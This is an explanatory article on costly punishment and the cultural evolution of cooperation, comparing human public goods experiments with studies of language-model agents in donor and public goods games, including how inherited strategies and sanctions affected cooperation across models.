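# Costly punishment and the cultural evolution of cooperation among language-model agents

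## What problem are punishment and inherited norms meant to solve?

A group does best when all its members contribute to a shared good, but each member does best by leaving the contributing to the others. Economists study costly punishment, in which someone gives up resources to reduce another's, as one answer to this problem. More recently, researchers have studied the same problem in groups of agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some experiments, the agents can give up resources to punish one another. In others, new agents receive the strategies of the predecessors who earned most, so strategies pass down through a population somewhat as customs do among people. Researchers call this process cultural evolution. Cooperation has lasted in groups running on some models and collapsed in groups running on others.

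The problem matters in practice when agents act for different people but draw on the same resources. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) imagine an assistant that books tables at many restaurants and cancels most of them at the last minute, which suits its user but harms the restaurants and other diners. They note that most safety tests at the time involved a single exchange between one model and one person, and such tests cannot detect this kind of harm.

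### The games

The public goods game is the plainest version of the difficulty. Each of N players receives e tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor a and shares the result equally among all the players, whatever each one gave. If player i gives cᵢ tokens and the whole group gives C, player i ends the round with

(e − cᵢ) + a × C / N

tokens. The multiplier a lies between 1 and N, and both limits matter. Because a is greater than 1, every token grows in the pot, so the group's total earnings are highest when everyone gives everything. Because a is smaller than N, a token returns only a/N to the player who gave it, which is less than one. Holding back a token therefore leaves a player better off by 1 − a/N, and the other players' choices make no difference to that sum. A player who cares only about personal earnings gives nothing.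 If all the players reason this way they reach a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and they all end up poorer than they could have been. A free-rider is a player who takes the benefit of the others' contributions and contributes little or nothing.

In the donor game, players meet in changing pairs, and one player in each pair can give up some resources so that the other receives more than the donor gave. Vallinder and Hughes start each agent with 10 units and double every gift, so a donor who gives up 5 units brings the recipient 10. Everyone gains over time if everyone donates, but a donor always ends the round with more by keeping everything. They also pair agents so that no two meet twice, which prevents the recipient from repaying the donor. A donor can be rewarded only if a third player learns of the gift and is generous in turn,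 a reputation-based process called indirect reciprocity.

Studies in this literature also use two other games. In a common-pool game, players take from a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much. In a collective-risk game, players must together contribute enough to reach a target, and if they miss it, each risks losing whatever they kept.

### What it takes to deter a free-rider

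In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven join the same pot and give everything, the pot holds 140 tokens, grows to 224 and pays each player 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20.

If six players give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 120 tokens grows to 192 and pays 27.43 to each player. The free-rider also keeps its own 20 tokens, for a total of 47.43. Giving those 20 tokens would have returned only 4.57 to the free-rider (20 × 1.6 / 7), so withholding them gained it 20 − 4.57 = 15.43. Each of the six cooperators gets 4.57 tokens less than under full cooperation.

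In the same experiment, an agent could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. Spending five tokens removes 15 from the free-rider, which leaves it a small profit. If each cooperator spends one token, the total is six, which removes 18 and eliminates that profit. The table shows each player's earnings, excluding the separate budget the experimenters provided for sanctions.

| What happens | Free-rider | Cooperator who pays | Cooperator who does not pay |
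|---|---|---|---|
| All seven give 20 tokens | – | – | 32.00 |
| One gives nothing, nobody punishes | 47.43 | – | 27.43 |
| One gives nothing, all six others pay 1 token | 29.43 | 26.43 | – |
| One gives nothing, five pay 1 token and one does not | 32.43 | 26.43 | 27.43 |

Punishing costs only one token, but contributions have already been made by then, so the punisher gets nothing back in that round. Any return comes later. If the free-rider contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other six players earns 4.57 more, including any cooperator who did not pay to punish. If all six pay, they spend 6 tokens and recover more than 27 between them. But each player does best when someone else spends the token instead, and if all six wait for that, nobody pays and the threat of punishment is not credible.

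A second-order free-rider cooperates but leaves costly punishment to others. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, describe the means of punishment as a public good, as open to exploitation as a forest or grazing land. Second-order free-riders are also hard to find, because when everyone contributes, an onlooker cannot tell who would punish and who would not (Perc, 2012, *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*).

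One remedy is pool punishment, in which players pay into a fund before anyone has misbehaved, and whoever does not pay is visible at once. Perc simulated this on a grid of players who copied their neighbours' strategies. In favourable conditions the fund could cover its costs with as many as half the players free-riding, but only once the cooperators who refused to pay into it had died out. Chen and colleagues instead let chance decide which cooperators punish in a given round, and those chosen split the bill. A freely mixing population could then settle at full cooperation, provided that enough of its members cooperated at the outset and the fines were large enough. Both models use very simple programmed strategies, so they show which arrangements can be stable in theory but leave open whether people or language models would contribute to punishment.

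### What people do

People in laboratory experiments pay to punish others, often when they have nothing to gain by it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), 112 students at the University of Zurich played the public goods game in early 1996. They played in groups of four, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. Each student received 20 tokens a period, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, a multiplier of 1.6. In the punishment periods, the students saw what each member had given and could then assign one another points, each of which cut the target's earnings by 10 percent. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points for the same person cost 30. The experimenters kept some groups together throughout (partners) and reshuffled the others every period (strangers).

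| Mean contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The decay in the left-hand column is typical. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments without punishment, in which players gave 40 to 60 percent of their tokens at first, but 73 percent of players gave nothing in the final period.

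The longer working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999), reports that students received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below the average of the others. Among partners, a shortfall of 14 tokens or more drew an average of 6.8 points. Partners who had held something back were punished on 125 occasions, and after 89 percent of these they gave more in the next period, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

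Long-term calculation is unlikely to explain why the others did not leave the paying to someone else, since strangers had almost no chance of meeting the same group again. In two further sessions the experimenters made sure that no two students met twice, and contributions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary strangers. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 when the rest had given 14 to 18, and the median rating of anger and annoyance was 6 out of 7. The ratings are suggestive, but they come from people who only imagined the player, had not taken part in the experiment and had no chance to pay for a punishment.

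Higher contributions did not raise earnings at first, because punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished. In the first period, groups with punishment earned roughly 40 percent less than groups without it. Partners caught up by the fourth period and strangers by the ninth. In the final period, groups with punishment earned about 20 percent more among partners and 10 percent more among strangers. Chen and colleagues, who also consider a follow-up experiment by the same two economists, note that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in those without it. An experiment with few rounds can easily capture the early losses from establishing a threat of punishment but end before the threat raises earnings.

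Those students had no say over whether they would face punishment. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose, in a design that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted for language models. In each session, twelve people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a sanctioning institution, a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, and a group without that power. Each group had its own pot, with a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then received 20 more tokens, and members of the sanctioning institution could spend one to add 1 token to another member's earnings or to remove 3. Many participants chose the sanction-free group at first and moved later. By the final round, 92.86 percent of the 84 participants were in the sanctioning institution, where they contributed 19.29 tokens to the pot on average, against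 3.21 in the other group. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each group.

The original experiment was small, with seven groups in one laboratory. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it exactly with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. Five of the laboratories met every criterion that the team had registered in advance. In every city, most participants ended in the sanctioning institution and gave far more there, but in Oxford and Warsaw they did not earn significantly more. The payoff formula suggests why. Members in Warsaw gave 18.02 tokens on average, which should have earned them about 50.8 if nobody punished. They earned 45.79, so sanctions were still consuming about 5 tokens per member in the last round. The same calculation gives about 6 tokens for Oxford but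 only 0.2 for the original experiment, where members had almost stopped punishing and the institution was most profitable.

All of this assumes that punishment falls on free-riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four and could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member. The paper defines antisocial punishment as punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. Students in Boston and Melbourne did little of it, while those in Muscat and Athens did the most. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. Revenge seems to be part of the explanation, since across the whole sample, people who were punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next.

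With punishment available, average contributions were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common, and ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. A free-rider who expects to be punished even after contributing has little reason to start contributing. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors raised their giving less for each punishment point they received (a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities). Herrmann and colleagues add that most earlier research came from places where antisocial punishment is rare. The Zurich figures are therefore a poor guide to human behaviour in general, and a language model that punishes cooperators may differ from students in Boston but resemble students elsewhere.

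### Agents and what they inherit

An agent in these experiments is a language model together with the text that a program gives it. For each decision, the program assembles a prompt with the rules of the game, a record of earlier rounds and a request for a choice. The program then extracts the choice from the model's short reply, calculates the payoffs and adds the result to the next prompt. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is whatever the record contains. Seven agents can be seven separate series of calls to the same model.

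The wording of the prompt affects how an agent's choices can be interpreted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show each agent its own choices and stated reasons from the last five rounds, along with anonymous data on what everyone did, and ask for a decision with a justification. They reshuffle the labels every round so that no agent can build a reputation, and they don't tell the agent what to aim for. Vallinder and Hughes tell their agents that the goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will survive. An agent that keeps everything under this second prompt may simply be following instructions, so its selfishness is harder to interpret. The stakes also differ from those in the human case, since the students took home real money and an agent's tokens are numbers in a text.

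Punishment works on players one at a time. A norm, a shared rule of conduct such as giving only to those who give, could do some of the same work if newcomers took it over from the players before them. For a population's behaviour to evolve in this way three conditions must hold, which Vallinder and Hughes take from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: members of the population behave differently. Agents do so because they run on different models or start from different prompts, and because chance enters into a model's output, so that one model given one prompt can write quite different strategies.
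- Transmission: behaviour passes from one member to another. Here it passes as text. The experimenter copies the strategies of surviving agents into the prompt of a new one, and the model underneath stays the same.
- Selection: some behaviours spread more than others. In the experiment the highest earners stay and the rest go. Outside it, Vallinder and Hughes expect users and developers to keep the agents that do their job best and replace the others.

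Selection by earnings can work against the players who sustain cooperation. Suppose newcomers to the seven-player group practise payoff-biased imitation, which means copying another player's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more it earned. An unpunished free-rider has 47.43 tokens to the cooperators' 27.43, so newcomers are most likely to copy the free-rider. Six punishment tokens reduce the free-rider's earnings to 29.43, which is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing but still more than the 26.43 left to the cooperators who paid to punish it. It takes eight tokens to push the free-rider below the punishers, but any cooperator who paid nothing then earns the most, so imitation would gradually reduce the number of punishers.

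By contrast, a newcomer who compared several groups would have reason to copy the cooperators, since members of a fully cooperative group earn 32 tokens each and members of a group of free-riders earn 20. Vallinder and Hughes, however, selected survivors from the top half of a single population, where a successful free-rider competes directly with the donors who made that success possible.

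## Does cooperation grow when agents inherit the strategies of successful predecessors?

Cooperation grew in some populations and faded in others, depending largely on the model. Vallinder and Hughes ran the donor game over ten generations with three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made gains that did not last, and GPT-4o agents gave little at the start and less at the end.

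### How strategies pass from one generation to the next

Each population has 12 agents, all running on the same model. Before the first round, every agent reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. The program repeats that strategy to the agent whenever the agent has to make a donation. Vallinder and Hughes set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.8.

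The agents then play 12 rounds. In each round, six agents donate and the other six receive, and the two groups swap roles after every round. A donor sees its own holdings, the recipient's holdings and a short history called a trace. The trace first shows what share of its holdings the recipient, A, gave to another agent, B, in the previous round. It then shows what B gave to C one round earlier, and what C gave one round before that. The agents do not know how many rounds there will be, so they cannot plan to keep everything in the last one.

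The extra steps in the trace address a known weakness of reputation. Under a rule known as image scoring, donors simply help those who have helped others. This keeps free-riders out as long as qb > c, where c is the cost of a gift to the donor, b is its value to the recipient and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. In this game b is twice c, and from the second round on every donor sees the recipient's last gift, so the condition holds. But image scoring is vulnerable to second-order free-riders, here agents who give to everybody. When there are no free-riders, these agents earn as much as the image scorers, so nothing stops them from becoming more common, and once they are common, free-riders can profit from their gifts.

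Theorists have identified eight types of norm that avoid this weakness when reputations are either good or bad. Under all eight, a donor with a good reputation keeps it after refusing someone with a bad one. To apply such a norm, a donor must know whom the recipient refused and how that agent had behaved. The trace is meant to give the donor the minimum information needed to do this. Vallinder and Hughes report an informal observation that the models they tried could not use a fuller history.

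An agent that receives in the last round ends up richer than one that donates. The program therefore resets everyone's holdings and plays the game a second time, so that each agent is a last-round recipient once. The six agents with the highest average over both games survive. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and final scores. The prompt presents these as advice from the best-performing half of the previous generation and instructs each newcomer to modify the advice to create its own strategy.

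With 12 agents and 12 rounds, some agents must meet more than once, contrary to Vallinder and Hughes's claim that no two do. The two halves swap roles together, so each agent can meet only the six in the other half, and it faces each of them twice on average. The pairing could still ensure that no donor gives to the same recipient twice, since each agent donates six times and has six possible recipients. The shorter version that Vallinder and Hughes presented at AAMAS 2025, a conference on multi-agent systems, omits the claim and gives no pairing rule. Because agents meet again, a recipient could later repay its donor directly. This probably matters little, because the prompt contains no record of earlier meetings, and a donor would recognise a past benefactor only if the donor's own name happened to appear in the trace.

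### How the score magnifies generosity

The study measures cooperation by the average number of units that agents hold after the last round. Since gifts are shares of a growing stock, their effects compound. Suppose that every donor gives the same fraction f of its holdings. Let D be the holdings of an agent about to donate and R those of an agent about to receive. After the round, the old recipient becomes the next donor and holds

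D′ = R + 2fD

while the old donor becomes the next recipient and holds

R′ = (1 − f)D.

Both start at 10. Repeating the step 12 times and averaging the two holdings gives these scores:

| Share that every donor gives | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 70% | 2,240 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

After the first few rounds, holdings grow by a nearly constant factor of f + √(f² − f + 1) per round, where f is the fraction donors give. The factor is 1.05 when donors give 10%, 1.37 when they give half and 2 when they give everything. Because this growth compounds, raising every gift from 10% to 20% adds 18 units to the final average, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds more than 3,000. A tenfold difference in score between two populations therefore reflects much less than a tenfold difference in generosity.

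The same arithmetic shows a strong incentive to free-ride. If everyone else gives half to whomever they meet, an agent that never gives finishes with about 778 units, averaged over the two games, while each of the others finishes with about 394 (ignoring the small losses that its refusals cause them). Such an agent would easily survive and pass on its strategy. Generosity can last only if donors treat free-riders badly enough to reverse that advantage.

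### What happened in the three models

In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an early 2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the two researchers, host Nathan Labenz put Claude's final scores at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini's at a couple of hundred. All five GPT-4o runs stayed below 40. On the table's scale, Claude's scores match a constant gift of between 70% and 80%, Gemini's a gift of a little over 40%, and GPT-4o's a gift of about 20% at most. Claude's scores were at least 15 times Gemini's, but gifts less than twice as large could produce that difference.

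Runs of the same model also differed widely. In two Claude populations, cooperation never rose substantially. Several Gemini populations became richer for a few generations before cooperation fell sharply. GPT-4o was more consistent, with cooperation declining in all five runs, although it started so low that it could not fall far.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a level of cooperation in three of five runs that GPT-4o never came near in this setting, but five runs are too few to show how often it would do so. Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", yet the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. More runs would not have been expensive, at $10.21 each for Claude and 9 cents each for Gemini. The supplement charts ten further Claude runs with the same settings.

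When the value of a gift was multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, cooperation still rose for Claude, changed little for Gemini and fell for GPT-4o. Scores cannot be compared across multipliers, because the highest possible average is about 1,081 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3.

Shortening the trace had more effect. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and did not grow at all among Gemini agents. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that agents may use the longer trace to judge whether a refusal was deserved, or may simply learn more from it about how generous the population is and so have a better idea of what to give.

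Vallinder said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the wording of the prompt also affected cooperation, though he had not tested this systematically. All the models cooperated when he told them outright to do so. Gentler hints, such as a reminder that others may return a favour, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o, but it gave far more when he assigned every agent the same personality profile, chosen to favour cooperation. Unlike Claude's, GPT-4o's cooperation never increased from one generation to the next in his runs, whatever the prompt, and he thought the same was true of Gemini.

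Vallinder also described one variation with a mixed population. The first generation had four agents on each model, and every later generation added two newcomers on each. The scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone, and they gradually fell. He thought the GPT-4o agents did well at first by taking advantage of the others, who became less generous in response. He expected a different outcome if one or two GPT-4o agents joined a Claude population that already cooperated, because the Claude agents would outnumber them and stop giving to them, but he had not tested this. This is only one variation, but it suggests that Claude's results depended on Claude agents meeting only one another, a condition that would rarely be guaranteed for agents acting for different users.

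### What the strategies became

The strategies themselves show more than the scores do. Vallinder and Hughes print a few from the first and tenth generations of each model, of which these figures give the opening gifts:

| Model | Opening gift, generation 1 | Opening gift, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% in all three examples | 62%, 55% and 60% |
| GPT-4o | 20%, 20% and "a small percentage" | 6%, 1% and 6% |
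| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "moderate", or no opening stated | "moderate", or no opening stated |

One of the GPT-4o strategies from the tenth generation shows how a population can get stuck at low levels of giving. It starts with a gift of 6%, adds 7 points if anyone in the trace gave more than 50%, subtracts 4 if anyone gave less than 25%, and never goes below 6%. If everyone follows it, no one gives enough to trigger the increase, so every gift stays at 6% and the average agent finishes with about 14 units.

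Claude's strategies changed in their treatment of free-riders as well as in their opening donations. A typical first-generation strategy gives the average of the three donations in the trace. In a group where everyone else gives 40%, an agent that gives nothing still receives 27% once the trace is full, because its zero is averaged with two 40% donations from further back in the chain. If everyone else follows this strategy, the free-rider ends with about 223 units and the others with about 172.

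Vallinder and Hughes picked a Claude strategy at random from the tenth generation. It sets each gift by taking a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own last gift, and adding 19 points, up to a ceiling of 89%. Under a separate rule for recipients who gave less than 24%, one who gave nothing receives 25%. In a population that follows these rules, gifts reach the ceiling by the third round, and the same free-rider would end with about 5,400 units, compared with about 9,700 for the others. These figures leave out the strategy's minor adjustments and the effect of one agent's refusals on everyone else's reputation, but they show how inheritance could have changed a strategy that rewards free-riding into one that does not.

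The later strategy still has the weakness that the longer trace was meant to fix. Suppose a donor follows it and gives a free-rider only 25%. The next donor sees that gift, and the free-rider's refusal further down the trace lowers the average again, so the first donor receives about 42%. If it had given the free-rider 89%, it would have received the full 89%. By giving less, it keeps an extra 64% of its holdings but then misses a gift worth more than twice as much. An agent that gives to everyone would therefore outperform the agents that enforce the rule.

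Hughes said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that, in preliminary experiments, Claude agents seemed to withhold gifts equally from those who had refused a free-rider and those who were just selfish. This also favours the simpler explanation of the trace test, that the longer history helped because it gave agents more information about the population.

Strategies also grew longer in all three models, most of all in Claude, but not all of the added text was refinement. One strategy calls for larger gifts in the final 14% of rounds, although the agents cannot tell when those are. Another includes a change after round 15, but the game lasts only 12 rounds. Selection cannot have favoured these clauses, because they could not have helped any agent. They more likely come from the prompt's instruction that each newcomer modify what it reads, which a model can always follow by adding a condition.

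### Why did giving rise among the Claude agents?

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations: that Claude populations start out more generous, that generous agents are more likely to survive in them, and that newcomers running on Claude tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read.

The evidence that a generous start matters comes from five Claude runs. In the first generation, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population starting below some threshold is bound to end in mutual refusal. The pattern is suggestive, and a small initial difference does matter, since a constant gift of 54% yields more than twice the score of a constant 44%. But if the first generation's generosity had no effect on success, the three most generous populations would still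 be the three successful ones one time in ten. A stronger test would give the first generation strategies of a chosen generosity and see where the populations end up. A generous start also can't explain why Claude did better than Gemini, since Gemini's agents were almost as generous at first.

To look for selection, Vallinder and Hughes took the run with the highest final score for each model and compared the agents that survived each generation with those that did not. The survivors were more generous in six of nine generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak, and it may be even weaker. If generous and selfish agents were equally likely to survive, the generous ones would still come out ahead in at least six of nine generations about a quarter of the time. Selection is also most likely to look favourable in a run chosen for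 its high final score.

The bias in newcomers' strategies is the hardest of the three to rule out. In the best Claude run, newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they often gave less. Average gifts in that Claude run rose by 4.35% per generation. If this is relative growth, it compounds to 47% over nine steps, which would raise a population's average gift from 54% to 79%, enough for a score of about 5,000. A model that made strategies slightly more generous each time it rewrote them could produce the whole trend, even if generous agents were no more likely to survive than selfish ones.

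If generous agents survive because donors reward them, the population has a norm that could withstand some free-riders. If the model merely makes every strategy it rewrites more generous, the rise in cooperation reflects the model's writing habits and is little evidence of what would happen once free-riders arrived. An intermediate possibility is that newcomers, who know the goal of the game and see the survivors' scores, work out for themselves that generosity raises scores in their population.

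Researchers can separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting by removing only selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did this with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a different task. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, each with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a task. In the version with selection, agents lost money for wrong answers and left the market when they went bankrupt. Their replacements received prompts that the model had rewritten from those of the most profitable agents. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the control version, the program removed two agents at random each round, and the model rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen survivors for the replacements. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%.

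With ten runs per version, the change in the control group was not statistically significant, but the market that rewarded accuracy ended with significantly higher accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore credit selection with raising accuracy but do not rule out a bias in the rewriting. If the drift in the control was real, rewriting alone would account for about half of the rise. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also turns selection off, in this case to study the tendencies of models that rewrite computer programs.

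A control of this kind for the donor game would pick six survivors at random in each generation and show their strategies to the newcomers under the usual prompt. If gifts still rose as fast in the Claude populations, selection would not be the cause. Vallinder and Hughes propose comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed population. Their result shows that giving rose across generations of Claude agents, but without either test, it remains unknown how much of the rise came from the survival of successful strategies.

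### What changed when donors could pay to punish

In the games described so far, the only penalty for selfishness is receiving a smaller gift. Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which a donor could spend x units to take 2x from the recipient, and the prompt included a warning that others might do the same to the agent. The average score rose substantially for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini, and changed little for GPT-4o.

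| Model | Encounters with punishment | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | 1,029 |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | 119 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | 4 |

The numbers in the last column are based on the assumption that the percentages cover both games in every generation. Six pairs, 12 rounds, two games, ten generations and five runs make 7,200 encounters. If the percentages cover only one game per generation, those numbers are half as large.

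Gemini's losses make sense because punishment destroys resources that would otherwise have multiplied. Suppose that everyone donates half of their holdings and one donor spends one unit on punishment in the first round. Three units disappear immediately, and by the end of the game the population is about 91 units poorer. Punishment can still be worthwhile if it makes selfish agents more generous, as it did among Fehr and Gächter's students, but Gemini's agents punished in one encounter out of seven and still ended up worse off. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that the agents punished too much. The punishment rates do not show whether the targets were free-riders or generous agents, and these two cases would need different explanations.

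Claude's improvement is more puzzling, since its agents punished a total of about four times across five runs. Deterrence could work this way, because a threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out. Members of the sanctioning institution in Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment had almost stopped punishing by the end, but they had seen punishment in earlier rounds. Hardly any of the Claude agents can have encountered it, so their only reason to fear it was the sentence in the prompt. That sentence may have led some of them to write more generous strategies at the start, and according to the table of scores, even a slightly more generous population ends up much richer.

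Chance could also explain the difference. More Claude runs improved substantially with punishment than without it, but each version had only five runs, and results varied greatly between runs of the same version. Even if all five populations had succeeded with punishment and only three of five without it, a gap that large in the same direction would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. One or two more runs that happened to start well could account for a higher average.

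To tell deterrence from luck, researchers would need many more runs and a way to separate the effect of threatening punishment from the effect of carrying it out. They could keep the warning in the prompt but have the program ignore any attempt to punish. If cooperation rose just as much, the wording would be responsible. They could also compare the first generation's gifts in the two versions, before any agent had inherited a strategy.

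### Later models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, although Vallinder and Hughes invited others in early 2025 to try newer ones. A programmer known as CakeCrusher has published *cultural_evolution*, a reimplementation for OpenAI's models, whose description includes charts from one run but no written results. Vallinder and Hughes's figures come from three models that their developers have since replaced.

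Their ranking may not hold for newer models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation changed sharply between generations of the same developer's models. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, at 71.5%.

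*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a different ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both findings can be right because the studies used different games and different OpenAI models, but neither study reran the donor game with inherited strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies much larger populations and another form of cultural evolution.

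The later experiment closest in subject is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where five agents play a donation game with changing partners. In one example, an agent running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner calculates that refusing would gain it 1 unit now, but that the bad reputation would lose it up to 5 in later rounds, so it decides to give. If newer models reason like this from the first round, a population may not need ten generations to become generous. Hughes had hoped that someone would test whether reasoning models would also spare a donor who had refused a free-rider. The example does not show this, because the agent considers only its own reputation.

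## Do agents choose groups that allow punishment, and do they pay to punish?

Agents in the donor game could not choose whether others could punish them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents that choice in SanctSim, a simulation adapted from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment with people. At the start of every round, each agent joins either a sanctioning institution or a group without sanctions. Agents running on four of the nine model versions joined the institution almost every time, while those running on o1-mini mostly stayed out. On every version, members of the institution gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

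The runs date from January to March 2025. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer directly. The other models, o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, are early OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The runs used o3-mini at three settings that control how much it reasons.

### How a round works

Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds of the public goods game, with a separate pot for each group. After contributing each round, members of the sanctioning institution see what the others gave and can spend tokens from a second endowment of 20. Each token they spend takes 3 from another member, as before, or gives that member 1 as a reward. The agents cannot talk to one another, and because their labels change every round, they cannot reward or punish a particular agent for what it did in earlier rounds.

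Earnings from the pot follow the usual formula, with 20 tokens to start, a multiplier of 1.6 and the pot divided among the members of the agent's own group. The sanctioning stage then gives agent i a further

20 − (tokens i spends) + (reward tokens i receives) − 3 × (punishment tokens i receives)

and the two amounts together make up the agent's earnings for the round. If all seven agents join one group, contribute everything and spend nothing on sanctions, each earns 32 + 20 = 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each earns 20 + 20 = 40. Individual agents can end up well outside this range. One o1-preview agent earned 66 tokens in a round in which others sent it 19 reward tokens, and one o1-mini agent finished its first round at about −10.71 because others had punished it.

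The temptation to free-ride is weaker in smaller groups. A contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to its owner in a group of seven and 0.8 in a group of two. A lone member gets back 1.6, so it gains by contributing. One o1-preview agent noted in round 14 that if it was alone in the institution, it could contribute all 20 tokens and earn 52. Human participants could not do this, because under the original rules, as Lo Iacono and colleagues describe them, a lone member made no decision and earned 40.

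Agents received the second endowment of 20 tokens whether or not they joined the institution, so it did not make joining more profitable. If only members had received it, joining would have earned an agent 20 tokens by itself, more than the 12 that separate full cooperation from none. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the endowment as something that members receive, but their appendix indicates that agents outside the institution received it too, as human participants did. In a sample record, an agent in the sanction-free group has 20 tokens from the second stage, and an o1-preview agent remarks that agents who gave nothing in that group earned 40. Average earnings confirm this, because o1-mini agents earned 39.83 tokens a round. Given how much they contributed and how rarely they joined the institution, they could have earned at most 28.8 if agents outside it had not received the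 endowment.

The agents may not have known this in the first round. The appendix shortens the standard prompt's description of the second stage to a heading marked "Only in SI" (the sanctioning institution). A reworded prompt for a later test mentions the extra tokens only for members of the institution. From the second round on, agents could see what everyone in both groups had earned.

### What the agents chose

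| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.62% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.52% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.86% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.00% | 0.60 | 69.33% |
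| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.62% | 0.08 | 51.43% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 42.86% | 0.22 | 7.24% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.57 | 70.48% | 0.88 | 29.52% |

DeepSeek-V3, which is not in the table, resembled GPT-4o. It contributed 14.34 tokens on average and chose the institution 98.48% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

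The human and agent figures measure slightly different things. Gürerk's 2007 thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, which includes the 2006 experiment, reports that people in the sanctioning institution contributed an average of 18.3 tokens over 30 rounds, while people in the other group contributed 2.9. The 92.9% is the share of people in the sanctioning institution in the last round, up from 36.9% in the first. The agents' figures cover all 15 rounds, and their contributions include both groups.

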